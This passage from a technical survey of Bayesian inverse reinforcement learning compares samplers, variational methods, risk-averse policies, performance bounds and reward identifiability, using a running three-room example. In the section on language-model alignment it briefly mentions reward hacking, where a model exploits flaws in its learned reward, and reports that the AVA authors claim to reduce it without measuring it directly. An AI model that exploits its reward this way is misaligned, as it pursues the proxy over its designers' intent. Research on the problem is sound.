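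This gap in the proof matters little in practice, because the theorem holds for expected return over a distribution of starting states, which is what people usually care about. It also holds when the transition probabilities change, since the value is still linear in the rewards. A learner can therefore compute the mean reward once and plan with it in any environment with the same states. No other policy does better on average than the resulting one, given the learner's beliefs, provided the learner finds out nothing more about the reward while acting.

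### The case for the most probable reward

Choi and Kim object that the posterior mean averages over the whole space of rewards, including those that don't fit the data, and can be inconsistent with the demonstrations. Their example has five states in a row. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the other returns to the leftmost state. The true reward is 0.1 at the left end, 1 at the right end and 0 between, so with γ = 0.9, the expert always tries to move right. The learner knows the three middle rewards and has seen the expert act in every state. Yet in the leftmost state, a planner that uses the posterior mean chooses the returning action, while one that uses the most probable reward acts like the expert.

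The prior probably explains much of this. Choi and Kim centred their two Gaussian priors on the true rewards, 0.1 and 1, with a variance of 1. But they required the rewards to lie between 0 and 1, which cuts off most of both curves. The truncated priors have means of about 0.47 and 0.54, so before the demonstrations, the two ends had almost equal expected rewards.

The feasible reward set is convex for an optimal expert, so any average of rewards inside it is also inside. The posterior mean can therefore fall outside the set only because the softmax likelihood gives some probability to rewards outside it. That probability should shrink as the expert provides more demonstrations.

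Still, the mean did worse than the most probable reward in several of their tests. On a simulated racetrack, a fast expert reached the goal in 20.4 steps on average. The policy planned from the most probable reward took 24.8 steps, and the one planned from the mean took 33.0. On grids where the learner had the correct Gaussian prior, the most probable reward gave a smaller error in the weights and a smaller policy loss. With a uniform prior, the results were mixed. The most probable weights were further from the true ones in every comparison, and on one grid the policy planned from them had a loss of 1.63, compared with 0.35 for the mean.

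If the prior and the likelihood were both right and the learner computed the posterior mean exactly, no alternative could do better on average. These results therefore suggest that at least one of those conditions failed. The experts in the grid tests were optimal rather than Boltzmann, so they didn't match the likelihood, and the learner had only a sampled estimate of the mean. It is hard to tell from the published figures which of these did more harm. In practice, every learner has an imperfect model and limited samples.

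Choosing the most probable reward also has a weakness when the posterior has several peaks, as Ramachandran and Amir note. If two rewards each have probability ½, the choice between them is arbitrary.

### PolicyWalk

The mean is an average over a space with one dimension per state, and it has no simple formula, even for a uniform prior. Ramachandran and Amir estimate it with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that move randomly through a space and, in the long run, spend time at each point in proportion to its probability. The average of the visited points approximates the mean.

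Their algorithm, PolicyWalk, moves on a grid of reward vectors with spacing δ:

1. Pick a random reward vector R on the grid.
2. Compute an optimal policy π for R by policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and switching to better actions until no action can be improved.
3. Pick one of R's neighbours on the grid at random and call it R̃.
4. Compute the action values of π under R̃.
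5. If some action now beats the one π takes, π is no longer optimal. In that case, run policy iteration again, starting from π, to get a new policy.
6. Move to R̃, together with its optimal policy, with probability min(1, P(R̃)/P(R)), where P is the posterior. Otherwise stay at R.
7. Return to step 3, and after enough steps, return the current reward as a sample.

Step 6 always accepts a move to a more probable reward and sometimes accepts a move to a less probable one. It uses only the ratio of two posterior probabilities, so the learner never has to compute the constant that makes the whole posterior add up to 1. (The softmax normaliser inside the likelihood doesn't cancel in this ratio, because it differs between R and R̃.)

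Steps 4 and 5 avoid most of the computation of a naive sampler, which would solve a new planning problem at every step to find the action values. While the policy stays fixed, the action values are linear in the rewards and quick to update. When the policy changes, the new one usually differs only slightly, so a few rounds of policy iteration are enough to find it.

Suppose PolicyWalk has reached (0.6, 1, 0) in the three-room example, with a spacing of 0.1, a uniform prior and the 100 trials from before. A proposal to raise C to 0.1 narrows the gap from 0.1 to 0.05, which makes the record about half as likely, so the algorithm accepts it about 50% of the time. If it accepts, a later proposal to lower B to 0.9 brings the gap back to 0.1, and the algorithm always accepts that move. It drifts this way along the ridge of rewards with a gap near 0.1, from (0.6, 1, 0) towards (0.6, 0, 1) and back,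 while trying other values of A. It has to travel the whole ridge many times before the average is reliable.

Gleave and Toyer wrote in 2022 that researchers had demonstrated Bayesian IRL only in relatively simple environments, such as small MDPs with discrete states. Choi and Kim report no result for the sampler on their grids with 576 and 1,024 features. Later samplers, such as the one in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), build on PolicyWalk.

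### How long the walk takes

A sampler is useful only if it approaches the posterior in a reasonable time. Ramachandran and Amir prove a bound on this time for a uniform prior, using a theorem from Applegate and Kannan's *Sampling and Integration of Near Log-Concave functions* (1991).

Let f be the logarithm of the density to sample from, defined on a cube with n dimensions and sides from −d to d. Suppose that f changes by at most L times the largest change in any coordinate. Suppose also that f is nearly concave, which means that between any two points it never dips more than b below the straight line joining its values there. Then a random walk on a grid comes within ε of the right distribution in

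O(n²d²L²e²ᵇ log(1/ε))

steps. The dependence on b is exponential. If f has deep valleys, the walk can get stuck on one side.

For the posterior, f is α times the sum of the observed action values. Under a fixed policy each value is linear in the rewards, so it has no valleys. Switching to the optimal policy can only raise it, and by a limited amount, because with rewards of at most R_max, every value lies between −R_max/(1 − γ) and R_max/(1 − γ). For N observations, this gives

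b = 2αN R_max/(1 − γ).

The proof uses N for the number of states as well, so it tacitly assumes that the number of observations doesn't outgrow the number of states. If R_max shrinks in proportion to 1/N, b stays constant. L is of order N, d is of order 1/N, and the bound becomes O(N² log(1/ε)). (The argument also works for the softmax likelihood, with b twice as large.)

Ramachandran and Amir say that the condition on R_max is no real restriction, since multiplying all the rewards by a constant afterwards leaves the optimal policy unchanged. However, this rescaling does change the likelihood, which depends on α times the action values.

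With 1,000 states, 1,000 observations, γ = 0.9, α = 5 and R_max = 1/1,000, no two action values can differ by more than 0.02. If there are two actions, the expert's probability of choosing the better one is then at most 52.5% under the model. The model thus assumes that even a competent expert chooses almost at random, so each observation carries hardly any information. The posterior is easy to sample mainly because it stays close to the prior.

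To describe the original expert using the smaller rewards, the designer has to multiply α by 1,000. Then αR_max returns to its original value, b is 100,000, and the bound contains a factor of e^200,000. In general, for an expert of fixed competence, the bound grows exponentially with the number of observations.

Even in the favourable case, with α = 5 and the small rewards, b is 100, and the constant hidden in the bound includes e²⁰⁰, or about 10⁸⁷. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that PolicyWalk is fast when the demonstrations are informative. It may still be fast, since an upper bound can be far too pessimistic.

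### Experiments

Ramachandran and Amir generated random MDPs with 10 to 1,000 states and drew each state's reward from a Gaussian. They simulated two imperfect experts. One used Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error learning method, which they stopped when its policy was reasonably close to optimal. The other maximised its total reward over the next k steps, with k slightly below the horizon of the task.

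Ramachandran and Amir compared a learner that used PolicyWalk and a uniform prior with Ng and Russell's algorithm. They plotted the distance between the learned and true rewards, and the policy loss with p = 1. The Bayesian learner did better on both, by a margin they call substantial. Neither expert was a Boltzmann expert, and the true rewards weren't drawn from the prior, so the method evidently tolerates some misspecification.

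The choice of baseline makes the comparison less informative, because Ng and Russell's linear program assumes an optimal expert and neither of these experts was optimal. The Bayesian learner may have won because its likelihood allows for mistakes, not because it keeps a distribution over rewards. Comparing it with a method that also allowed for mistakes but returned a single reward would have separated these explanations. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, which the paper cites and which is designed to match even an imperfect expert, could also have served as a baseline.

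Distance to the true reward is also a poor measure, and it favours the posterior mean. Where the data leave a reward undetermined, the mean stays near the middle of the prior, which is zero here, and most of the true rewards were also near zero. Ng and Russell's program tends to push rewards to their bounds. In the three-room example, its answer of (1, −1, −1) is 2.27 from the true reward and the posterior mean of (0.6, 0.5, 0.5) is only 0.71 from it, but both lead to the same choices before and after the change. The zero reward gives the planner no guidance, yet its distance of 1.17 makes it closer than (1, −1, −1).

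Choi and Kim's comparison shows the same problem on a larger scale. On a 24 × 24 grid with 36 features, maximum margin planning found weights 0.85 away from the true ones, but its policy fell short of the expert's by 10.74. A method that fits the reward so that the resulting policy resembles the expert's found weights 3.77 away, yet its policy fell short by only 0.15. Policy loss is therefore the one of the two measures in the 2007 experiments that matters for a learner that has to act.

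In a separate test, Ramachandran and Amir checked the posterior itself. For an MDP with 16 states, they generated many rewards and kept those that led the expert to produce the same trajectory. They then plotted the kept rewards for two states beside PolicyWalk's samples for the same states, and judged the two sets of points to be very close. The check is sensible because it tests the whole distribution and not just its mean, but it covers only two of the 16 rewards and compares them by eye. The result is hard to reconcile with the unnormalised likelihood, which would have pushed the samples towards high rewards everywhere. The code may have used the correct normaliser even though the formula omits it.

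The last experiment tested whether knowledge of a domain can improve the prior. In simulated adventure games, an agent explores a dungeon, collects treasure, and avoids guards and traps. A state is a list of yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent has the key or whether a door is locked. States that differ in only one fact usually have similar rewards, since it hardly matters whether the door is locked once the agent has picked up the treasure. The Ising prior can express this by treating such states as neighbours. Ramachandran and Amir filled the dungeons with objects from a database of common-sense knowledge and found that the Ising prior gave rewards significantly closer to the true ones than the uniform and Gaussian priors did. They report only this measure for these games, so it isn't clear whether an agent using the better prior would also have played better.

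## Computing the posterior and acting on it

PolicyWalk may have to solve a new planning problem for each candidate reward, which makes it slow on anything but small MDPs. When it finishes, the learner has thousands of sampled rewards but can follow only one policy. Later researchers have greatly reduced the computation needed for the posterior and found ways to use it besides planning with the mean reward.

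### Climbing to the most probable reward

Choi and Kim avoid sampling by looking for the single most probable reward. Their algorithm starts from some reward and repeatedly changes it in the direction that raises the posterior fastest. Finding that direction requires calculating how a small change in the rewards affects the optimal values.

The value of a fixed policy is a linear function of the rewards, and the optimal value is the maximum of these functions over all policies. Its graph is therefore made of flat pieces that meet where the optimal policy changes. On each piece, the derivative of a state's value with respect to the reward in state y is the expected discounted number of visits to y.

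Each piece is also the set of rewards under which one policy is optimal, and Ng and Russell's inequalities describe this set. The algorithm stores the inequalities for every policy it finds. If a later reward satisfies a policy's inequalities, the algorithm reuses that policy instead of planning again. This reuse made the search 1.5 to 4.2 times as fast. On 24 × 24 grids, the search converged much sooner than the sampler.

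Choi and Kim express earlier methods as searches for the most probable reward, so a designer can combine one method's likelihood with a different prior. On a grid with 36 features, maximum entropy IRL found weights 6.05 away from the true ones, and its policy had a loss of 0.33. With the same likelihood and the Gaussian prior from which the true weights had been drawn, the error fell to 0.83 and the loss to 0.19, but a real designer rarely has such an accurate prior.

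Gradient search may stop at a local peak, and it returns only one reward even if many are equally probable. In the three-room example with a uniform prior and the 100 trials from before, every reward with a gap of about 0.1 is equally probable. A search from zero ends near (0.07, −0.03, −0.03), so the agent still goes to A once a2 leads to B for certain. A search from (0.5, 1, 0) ends near (0.57, 0.97, −0.03), so the agent goes to B. The agent's choice therefore depends on where the search started, and nobody could tell this from the learned reward alone.

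### Sampling values instead of rewards

Bajgar and colleagues, in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, keep sampling but reverse the order of the calculation. Their algorithm, ValueWalk, proposes a set of optimal action values and works out which rewards would produce them:

R(x, a) = Q(x, a) − γE[max over b of Q(y, b)].

This is the usual equation for optimal action values, rearranged. Computing values from rewards requires planning, because the value of an action depends on the best choices in all later states. The proposed values already account for those choices, so computing the rewards from them takes one subtraction per action.

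In the three-room example, suppose the sampler proposes 0.6 for a1, 0.5 for a2, and 1.2, 2 and 0 for being in rooms A, B and C. Then

R(s, a1) = 0.6 − 0.5 × 1.2 = 0,
R(s, a2) = 0.5 − 0.5 × (½ × 2 + ½ × 0) = 0,
R(B) = 2 − 0.5 × 2 = 1,

and in the same way A gets 0.6 and C gets 0. The proposed values at s give the likelihood, and the rewards give the prior probability. (The sampler also multiplies the prior by a correction for the change of variables, though Bajgar and colleagues found that leaving it out made little difference.)

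This calculation is easy to differentiate, so ValueWalk can use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. That method uses the gradient of the posterior to propose points that are far away but still probable, whereas PolicyWalk only steps to a neighbouring point on its grid. The table gives the seconds needed per effective sample, where the number of effective samples is adjusted for correlation between samples.

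| Sampler | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |
| PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

With 144 states, the better sampler made PolicyWalk about 13 times as fast, and working from values, as ValueWalk does, was another 24 times faster. On the smallest grid, the rewards sampled by PolicyWalk and ValueWalk did not differ significantly in statistical tests.

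Listing the mean reward of each square in that grid also leaves out how the rewards depend on each other. The expert always heads for a corner where the task ends. It may be seeking a reward there, or it may be trying to get away from unpleasant squares. The posterior therefore allows the corner to have a mildly negative reward, but only if other squares have negative rewards too.

For continuous states, ValueWalk samples the parameters of a function that approximates the action values. Bajgar and colleagues tested this version on three simulated control tasks: balancing a pole, swinging up a double pendulum and landing a spacecraft. It needed fewer demonstrations than AVRIL, another Bayesian method, to approach the expert's performance, although both came close with 15. But training took 2 to 19 hours, compared with 1 to 5 minutes for AVRIL.

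### Fitting a distribution to the posterior

AVRIL comes from Chan and van der Schaar's *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021). It uses variational inference, which picks a simple family of distributions and looks for the member q closest to the posterior. Closeness is measured by the KL divergence, which satisfies

KL(q‖posterior) = log P(O) − [average of log P(O | R) under q − KL(q‖prior)].

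The term log P(O) is hard to compute but doesn't depend on q, so maximizing the bracket is enough.

AVRIL trains one neural network to give a mean and standard deviation for each reward and another to give a single estimate of the action values Q. For each recorded step, in which the expert takes a in x and then b in y, it adds up

log P(a | x, Q) − KL(q‖prior) + λ log q(Q(x, a) − γQ(y, b)).

The first term fits the expert's actions. The second keeps the reward distribution close to the prior, and the third makes it consistent with the estimated values. The designer sets λ.

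This is fast because it never solves a planning problem, but it distorts the learner's uncertainty. Suppose the prior for one reward is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and the estimated values imply a reward of exactly 0. The last two terms are then together largest when q has a variance of (1 − λ)σ², which falls to zero if λ reaches 1. Repeating the same step in the data multiplies both terms equally, so more data of this kind doesn't change the variance.

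Real runs show a similar but less regular sensitivity to λ. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues report in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that on a 3 × 3 grid, AVRIL's posterior was almost the same as the prior when λ was 0.1. When λ was 0.5, nearly all the standard deviations were close to zero. When λ was 0.2, five of the nine standard deviations were below 0.2, when they should have been between 40 and 64.

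QVIRL fits a distribution over the optimal action values instead of a single estimate. A neural network outputs a mean and standard deviation for each action value, and a short vector used to calculate how strongly any two values are correlated. These correlations matter because demonstrations only reveal differences between action values. A learner may be sure that a1 is worth 0.1 more than a2 without knowing whether they are worth 0.6 and 0.5 or 5.6 and 5.5.

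QVIRL then uses the same equation as ValueWalk to turn the distribution over values into one over rewards. But the maximum of several Gaussian variables isn't Gaussian, so QVIRL replaces it with a Gaussian that has approximately the right mean and variance. A simpler option is to use the action with the highest mean, but this underestimates the maximum when the learner is unsure which action is best. For two independent Gaussian values with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the maximum is 0.56 on average, but the simpler option gives 0.

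QVIRL also has to average the expert's action probabilities over the uncertain values. For two actions, its approximation is the Boltzmann formula with the expected gap divided by

√(1 + 3α²v/π²),

where v is the variance of the gap. With α = 5 and an expected gap of 0.1, a learner that is certain of the gap predicts a1 62% of the time. If the standard deviation of the gap is 0.5, the prediction falls to about 57%.

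Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues tested the posterior on 100 random 8 × 8 grids, each with five demonstrations of up to five steps. A well-calibrated posterior's 90% intervals should contain the true reward about 90% of the time. QVIRL's did so in 90.1% of states, ValueWalk's in 88.8% and AVRIL's in only 52.1%, even though the experimenters had tuned λ in AVRIL's favour.

QVIRL also reached the expert's level with fewer demonstrations than the methods it was compared with in Lunar Lander and a highway-driving task. It then learned to play two Atari games from screen pixels, which Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues say no Bayesian IRL method had done. With 20 demonstrations, it scored 19.7 in Pong and 701 in Space Invaders. IQ-Learn, which learns a single estimate of the action values, scored 20.0 and 740, so the posterior didn't improve play here.

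QVIRL predicted the expert's moves in new Atari games better than the other methods, but not well. Its average log-likelihood in Space Invaders was −5.19. An Atari game has at most 18 actions, and guessing uniformly among 18 would have done better, at −2.89. QVIRL seems to have given very low probability to many of the expert's moves without losing much of the game score.

Several of the tests were also favourable to QVIRL, because the simulated experts were Boltzmann experts and QVIRL was given the correct α. When the experimenters gave it a wrong α on the grids, underestimating the expert's competence was generally less harmful than overestimating it. In continuous tasks, the designer has to choose how much weight to give the prior, and the method needs extra recorded transitions to learn about places the expert doesn't visit. For Atari, the experimenters designed a separate prior for each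 game.

### The mean reward and the worst cases

A learner that plans with the mean reward gets the highest expected return, but it may take a small risk of a very bad outcome. Suppose a2 in the three-room example now always leads to B, and the learner knows that A has a reward of 0.6. Its posterior gives B a reward of 1 with probability 80%, 0 with probability 15% and −1 with probability 5%. The mean for B is 0.75, so the learner takes a2.

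| Reward of B | Probability | Loss from taking a1 | Loss from taking a2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0 | 15% | 0 | 0.6 |
| −1 | 5% | 0 | 1.6 |

The 90% value at risk is the smallest number that the loss stays at or below with at least 90% probability. For a2, the loss is 0 with probability 80% and at most 0.6 with probability 95%, so the value at risk is 0.6. For a1 it is 0.4.

The conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss over the worst 10% of the probability. For a2, half of that 10% has a loss of 1.6 and half has a loss of 0.6, so the CVaR is 1.1. For a1 it is 0.4. A learner that minimises either value at risk or CVaR chooses a1, although this raises its expected loss from 0.17 to 0.32. Value at risk does not depend on how bad the very worst cases are. If the worst reward for B were −10 instead of −1, the value at risk of a2 would still be 0.6, but its CVaR would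 be 5.6.

On the random grids, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues compared policies that maximise the expected return with policies that maximise the average return over the worst 10% of the posterior. They scaled the returns so that a random policy scores 0 and the best policy scores 100 under the true reward. The last two columns show how every policy performs under ValueWalk's posterior.

| Policy | True return | Average return over the posterior | Average over the worst 10% |
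|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk, mean | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| ValueWalk, CVaR | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL, mean | 70.8 | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL, CVaR | 66.9 | 89.6 | 49.7 |
| AVRIL, mean | −22.2 | 5.4 | −86.3 |
| AVRIL, CVaR | 36.7 | 27.1 | 14.0 |
| Best policy under the true reward | 100 | 64.0 | −4.1 |

QVIRL's cautious policy lowered average return by about 17 points and raised worst-case return by only 0.7, a gain well within the experimental error. QVIRL probably approximates the extreme cases less accurately than the mean. AVRIL's cautious policy did better than its ordinary policy by every measure, mainly because the ordinary policy was so poor.

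A cautious learner would reject the policy that is best under the true reward. The demonstrations cover at most 25 of the 64 squares, and this policy freely crosses the others, which the learner has no reason to consider safe.

It also matters whether the learner guards against a low return or a large loss. The worst returns often come from candidate rewards that are low everywhere, under which no policy can do well. Loss is how far a policy's return falls short of the best policy's under the same reward, so a learner that guards against loss focuses on the rewards for which its choice of policy makes a difference.

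### Bounding the shortfall

Brown and Niekum use value at risk to estimate how far a given policy might fall short of the best policy under the expert's true reward. In *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, their method works as follows:

1. Sample N rewards from the posterior, with the absolute values of the feature weights adding up to 1. Without this restriction, multiplying a reward by a constant could make the loss as large as one liked.
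2. For each reward, calculate the policy's loss.
3. Sort the losses from smallest to largest, and report one slightly above the desired percentile.

With 1,000 independent samples, a 95% confidence bound on the 95% value at risk is the 961st smallest loss. The simple estimate is the 950th, and the extra 11 places allow for sampling error.

They tested this on 200 random 9 × 9 grids, using Abbeel and Ng's projection algorithm to learn the policy. The average excess of the bound over the true loss was 0.94 after one demonstration, 0.25 after five and 0.13 after nine. The bound was at least as large as the true loss in 98% of cases. An earlier bound by Syed and Schapire gave 143, 64 and 48 for the same numbers of demonstrations, and would have needed 23,146 demonstrations to reach 0.94. No policy can lose more than 10 on these grids, so the earlier bound gives no information with fewer than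 about 200 demonstrations.

The two bounds rest on different assumptions. Syed and Schapire's holds for every possible set of weights and requires no model of how the expert makes mistakes. Brown and Niekum's can exclude rewards that the demonstrations make improbable, but it depends on the prior and the Boltzmann model.

Their driving test shows the benefit of ignoring improbable rewards. The learner saw one demonstration of 100 steps in which the driver changed lanes at random and avoided collisions. It then ranked three policies: one that drove safely but preferred the right lane, one that ignored other cars and one that tried to hit them. The value-at-risk bounds were 0.85, 1.09 and 2.44 respectively, which ranked the policies correctly. A worst-case bound based only on feature expectations ranked the safe driver last, because that driver's use of the lanes differed most from the demonstration.

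The bounds can fail when the learner's model of the expert is wrong. Brown and Niekum had simulated experts act at random 20% of the time. When the learner assumed a nearly perfect expert, with α = 50, its bounds were often too low. Values of α above 1 and up to 10 gave accurate bounds. In the three-room example, the learner that watched a perfect expert take a1 20 times put over 99.9% of its probability on (1, 0, 0). If a2 then became a sure route to B, the learner would report a value at risk of 0 for taking a1, but the true loss would be 0.4. The 95% confidence accounts only for error from sampling the posterior, not for error in the posterior itself.

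### Choosing the next demonstration

If the bound is too high, the learner can request more demonstrations. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues let the learner use one of two rules to choose the state from which the expert starts.

Reward EIG picks the state where a demonstration has the highest expected information gain about the reward, meaning the largest expected drop in the entropy of the posterior. Suppose the learner still can't tell (0.6, 1, 0) from (0.6, 0, 1), which leaves one bit of uncertainty. Another demonstration from s would gain nothing. But if the environment also has a hallway with one door to B and another to C, a Boltzmann expert with α = 5 would pick the better room 99.3% of the time, so a single choice there would gain about 0.94 bits on average.

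The other rule, ActiveVaR, comes from *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and is meant to reduce the value at risk of the learner's policy loss. The two rules can lead to different queries. If the learner doesn't know which of two terrible rooms is worse, finding out would provide information, but it wouldn't change a policy that avoids both.

On the random grids, the learner made up to 30 requests using Reward EIG, and the expert demonstrated at most five steps each time. QVIRL did nearly as well as ValueWalk, while AVRIL stopped improving after about 10 requests. In Lunar Lander, QVIRL chose among 100 candidate states, and the expert demonstrated ten steps per request. Both rules did substantially better than choosing states at random. These tests require putting the expert in any state the learner chooses, which is easy in a simulator but may be impossible with a real spacecraft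 or patient.

### Language models

*Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment* (Cai, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) applies AVRIL to text. The state is the text so far, and each action adds a token, which is a word or piece of a word. The method, AVA, infers a Gaussian distribution over the reward for each token, whereas common methods learn only from the difference in reward between whole answers. AVA can learn from example answers alone or from pairs in which a person marked the better answer.

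Cai and colleagues measured how often the learned reward was higher for the answer people preferred. They used three datasets, on harmlessness, helpfulness and summaries, and trained two small models on each. AVA was right between 61.8% and 74.8% of the time, which was 0.3 to 7.3 percentage points better than the standard Bradley–Terry method. They then used the rewards to train Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, and compared its answers with those of the same model trained on Bradley–Terry rewards:

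| Task | AVA better | Tie | AVA worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 9.2% | 81.7% | 9.1% |
| Helpfulness | 1.8% | 97.2% | 1.0% |
| Summaries | 18.5% | 66.3% | 15.2% |

The more accurate reward therefore improved the answers only slightly. Cai and colleagues interpret their results as a reduction in reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in the learned reward, but they didn't measure reward hacking directly.

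They also make little use of the posterior. The training maximises the mean reward and ignores the standard deviations, and none of the tests check whether those standard deviations are accurate. The rewards for individual tokens are also uncertain because potential shaping can move reward from one token to another without changing which answers a Boltzmann expert would write. The demonstrations therefore can't determine how much each token contributed, so the prior and the design of the network have to. *X-KD* (2026), which concerns training one language model on the outputs of another, also builds on AVRIL's objective.

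## Which further observations identify the reward

The Bayesian learner in the three-room example couldn't distinguish the rewards (0.6, 1, 0) and (0.6, 0, 1), however long it watched, but other kinds of observation might have helped. A reward is identifiable from a kind of data if unlimited data of that kind would determine it up to a stated set of transformations, such as adding a constant.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, treat each data source as a function that turns a reward into data. An optimal expert turns a reward into a policy, and a person who compares recordings turns it into a list of preferences. With enough data, a sensible learner finds a reward that would have produced the same data as the true one. Each data source therefore divides all possible rewards into groups that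 would produce the same data, and the learner can at best identify the group that contains the true reward.

Ambiguity in the data does no harm to a later task, such as computing an optimal policy, if all the rewards that the data can't tell apart give the same result in that task. In the three-room example, data from a Boltzmann expert can't tell apart the rewards that satisfy A − ½(B + C) = 0.1. All of these rewards make a1 the better action in the original environment, but if a2 always leads to B, some make a1 better and others make a2 better.

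### Demonstrations and comparisons

An optimal expert reveals which actions are best but not by how much. One can construct a reward that explains its policy by picking any value for each state, then setting the rewards so that the expert's actions achieve these values and every other action falls short by an arbitrary amount.

A Boltzmann expert's mistakes also reveal the differences in value between actions, so the only ambiguity left is from potential shaping and from moving reward between an action's possible outcomes. Skalse and colleagues prove that a maximum causal entropy expert leaves exactly the same ambiguity.

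The learner can also ask a person which of two recorded runs is better. A common assumption is that the person picks each run with probability proportional to exp(α × its return). With α = 5 and the true rewards of the three-room example, the person prefers a run ending in B to one ending in A 88% of the time, and a run ending in A to one ending in C 95% of the time. From these frequencies, the learner can infer that B − A = 0.4 and A − C = 0.6 without changing the environment.

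If the person can compare fragments of any length, their preferences also determine the reward's additive constant. If they prefer a single step to an empty recording with probability P, the reward for that step is log(P/(1 − P))/α. However, it is hard to see how someone could judge consistently whether an event is better than an empty recording.

A person who never errs gives less information. In the three-room example, their comparisons of complete runs show only that B is better than A and A is better than C. The order would be the same if A were worth 0.4, but then a2 would be the better action in the original environment. Skalse and colleagues note that such comparisons may not give enough information to plan when outcomes are random. The person could instead compare a sure visit to A with a gamble that reaches B with probability p and C otherwise. Their preference would switch at p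 = 0.6, which puts A's reward 60% of the way from C's to B's.

| Data from the three-room example | What the learner finds out | Enough to plan in the original environment? | Enough once a2 always leads to B? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal expert | A > ½(B + C) | Yes | No |
| Boltzmann expert | A − ½(B + C) = 0.1 | Yes | No |
| Error-free comparisons of complete runs | B > A > C | No | Yes |
| Boltzmann comparisons of complete runs | B − A = 0.4, A − C = 0.6 | Yes | Yes |
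| Boltzmann comparisons of fragments | A = 0.6, B = 1, C = 0 | Yes | Yes |

The optimal expert and the error-free comparisons each provide information that the other lacks. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two such sources always leaves less ambiguity than either leaves alone, and here the combination is enough for both environments.

The advantage of noisy data depends on the noise having the assumed form. If the person gives the wrong answer 5% of the time regardless of which recordings are compared, we can learn only the order of the recordings from the frequencies.

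### Why new dynamics demand more

If the reward can depend on where an action leads, the learner can move reward between outcomes. For example, it can add −10 for reaching B through a2 and +10 for reaching C through a2. These additions cancel on average in the original environment, where a2 is equally likely to lead to B or C. But if the environment changes so that a2 always leads to B, the value of a2 under the altered reward is 1 − 10 = −9.

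Skalse and colleagues prove that this can happen in any environment and with any number in place of −10. For each action whose outcome probabilities change, the altered rewards must average to the old expected reward under the old probabilities and to the chosen number under the new ones. These two linear equations always have a solution because two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other. A learner that knows only the action values in the old environment therefore has no guarantee about these actions in the new one.

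The designer can exclude such extreme rewards by assuming that the reward depends only on the current state and action, but this assumption doesn't solve the problem. The reward (0.6, 0.5, 0.5) satisfies it, explains the Boltzmann expert's behavior perfectly and still leads the agent to the wrong room after the change.

### All the rewards behind one policy

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out exactly which rewards of this form fit a given policy. They assume a maximum causal entropy expert, with a weight of λ on the entropy bonus. If v(x) is the value of state x to this expert, including the entropy bonus, its policy is

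π(a | x) = exp((R(x, a) + γE[v(y)] − v(x))/λ).

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

R(x, a) = λ log π(a | x) + v(x) − γE[v(y)].

A learner that has watched the expert for long enough knows π and the transition probabilities, and Cao and colleagues assume that it also knows λ and γ. It doesn't know v, and the policy gives no information about it. To see why, choose any function v and define R by the formula. Then

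λ log Σₐ exp((R(x, a) + γE[v(y)])/λ) = λ log Σₐ π(a | x) exp(v(x)/λ) = v(x),

because the probabilities add up to 1. This is the planning equation for such an expert, and it has only one solution, so v really is the value function for R, and π is the optimal policy. Every choice of v therefore gives a reward that fits, and no other rewards do.

Counting unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find. The action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers. The n missing numbers are the values v(x).

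Subtracting a function Φ from v adds γE[Φ(y)] − Φ(x) to the reward. Ordinary potential shaping, which preserves the optimal policies in every environment, adds γΦ(y) − Φ(x), where y is the state the agent actually reaches. E[Φ(y)] instead averages Φ over next states using the old transition probabilities, so it goes out of date when they change.

In the three-room example, let Φ be 1 in B, −1 in C and 0 elsewhere. With γ = 0.5, ordinary shaping lowers the reward for staying in B by 0.5 and raises the reward for staying in C by 0.5. It also adds 0.5 for entering B and subtracts 0.5 for entering C. A reward that depends only on the state and action can include only the average of the two entry amounts, which is zero, so the result is (0.6, 0.5, 0.5). This reward undervalues a sure route to B by 0.5 because the averaging cancelled the 0.5 for entering B.

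### A second environment

Now suppose the learner can also watch the same expert after the change. With α = 5, the expert takes a1 62% of the time in the original environment. In the changed environment, it takes a2, and so goes to B, 88% of the time. The log-odds, divided by α, give the gaps:

A − ½(B + C) = log(0.62/0.38)/5 ≈ 0.1,
B − A = log(0.88/0.12)/5 ≈ 0.4.

The second equation gives B = A + 0.4, and substituting this into the first gives C = A − 0.6. The rewards are now known up to an added constant, which doesn't affect any choice. An optimal expert would have taken a1 in the first environment and a2 in the second, and from those choices we could infer only that B ≥ A ≥ ½(B + C).

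Cao and colleagues give a general condition for two environments to be enough. Each environment has its own unknown value function, but the reward is the same in both, so the two formulas for R must agree. If two different pairs of value functions both satisfy this requirement, the differences between them, w and w̃, must satisfy

w(x) − γE[w(y)] = w̃(x) − γ̃Ẽ[w̃(y)]

for every state and action, where the tildes mark the second environment. If this is possible only when w or w̃ is constant, the reward is identifiable up to a constant. Roughly, the condition requires the actions to have sufficiently varied effects.

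The two versions of the three-room example don't satisfy this condition. The calculation above worked because it also assumed that the expert cares only about rooms. If the expert may care about actions too, the learner can raise the reward for A by 1 and subtract 1 for taking a1. Since a1 leads to A in both environments, observing the expert in them can't show whether the penalty is correct. In a third environment where a2 leads to A for certain, the altered reward would overvalue a2 by 1.

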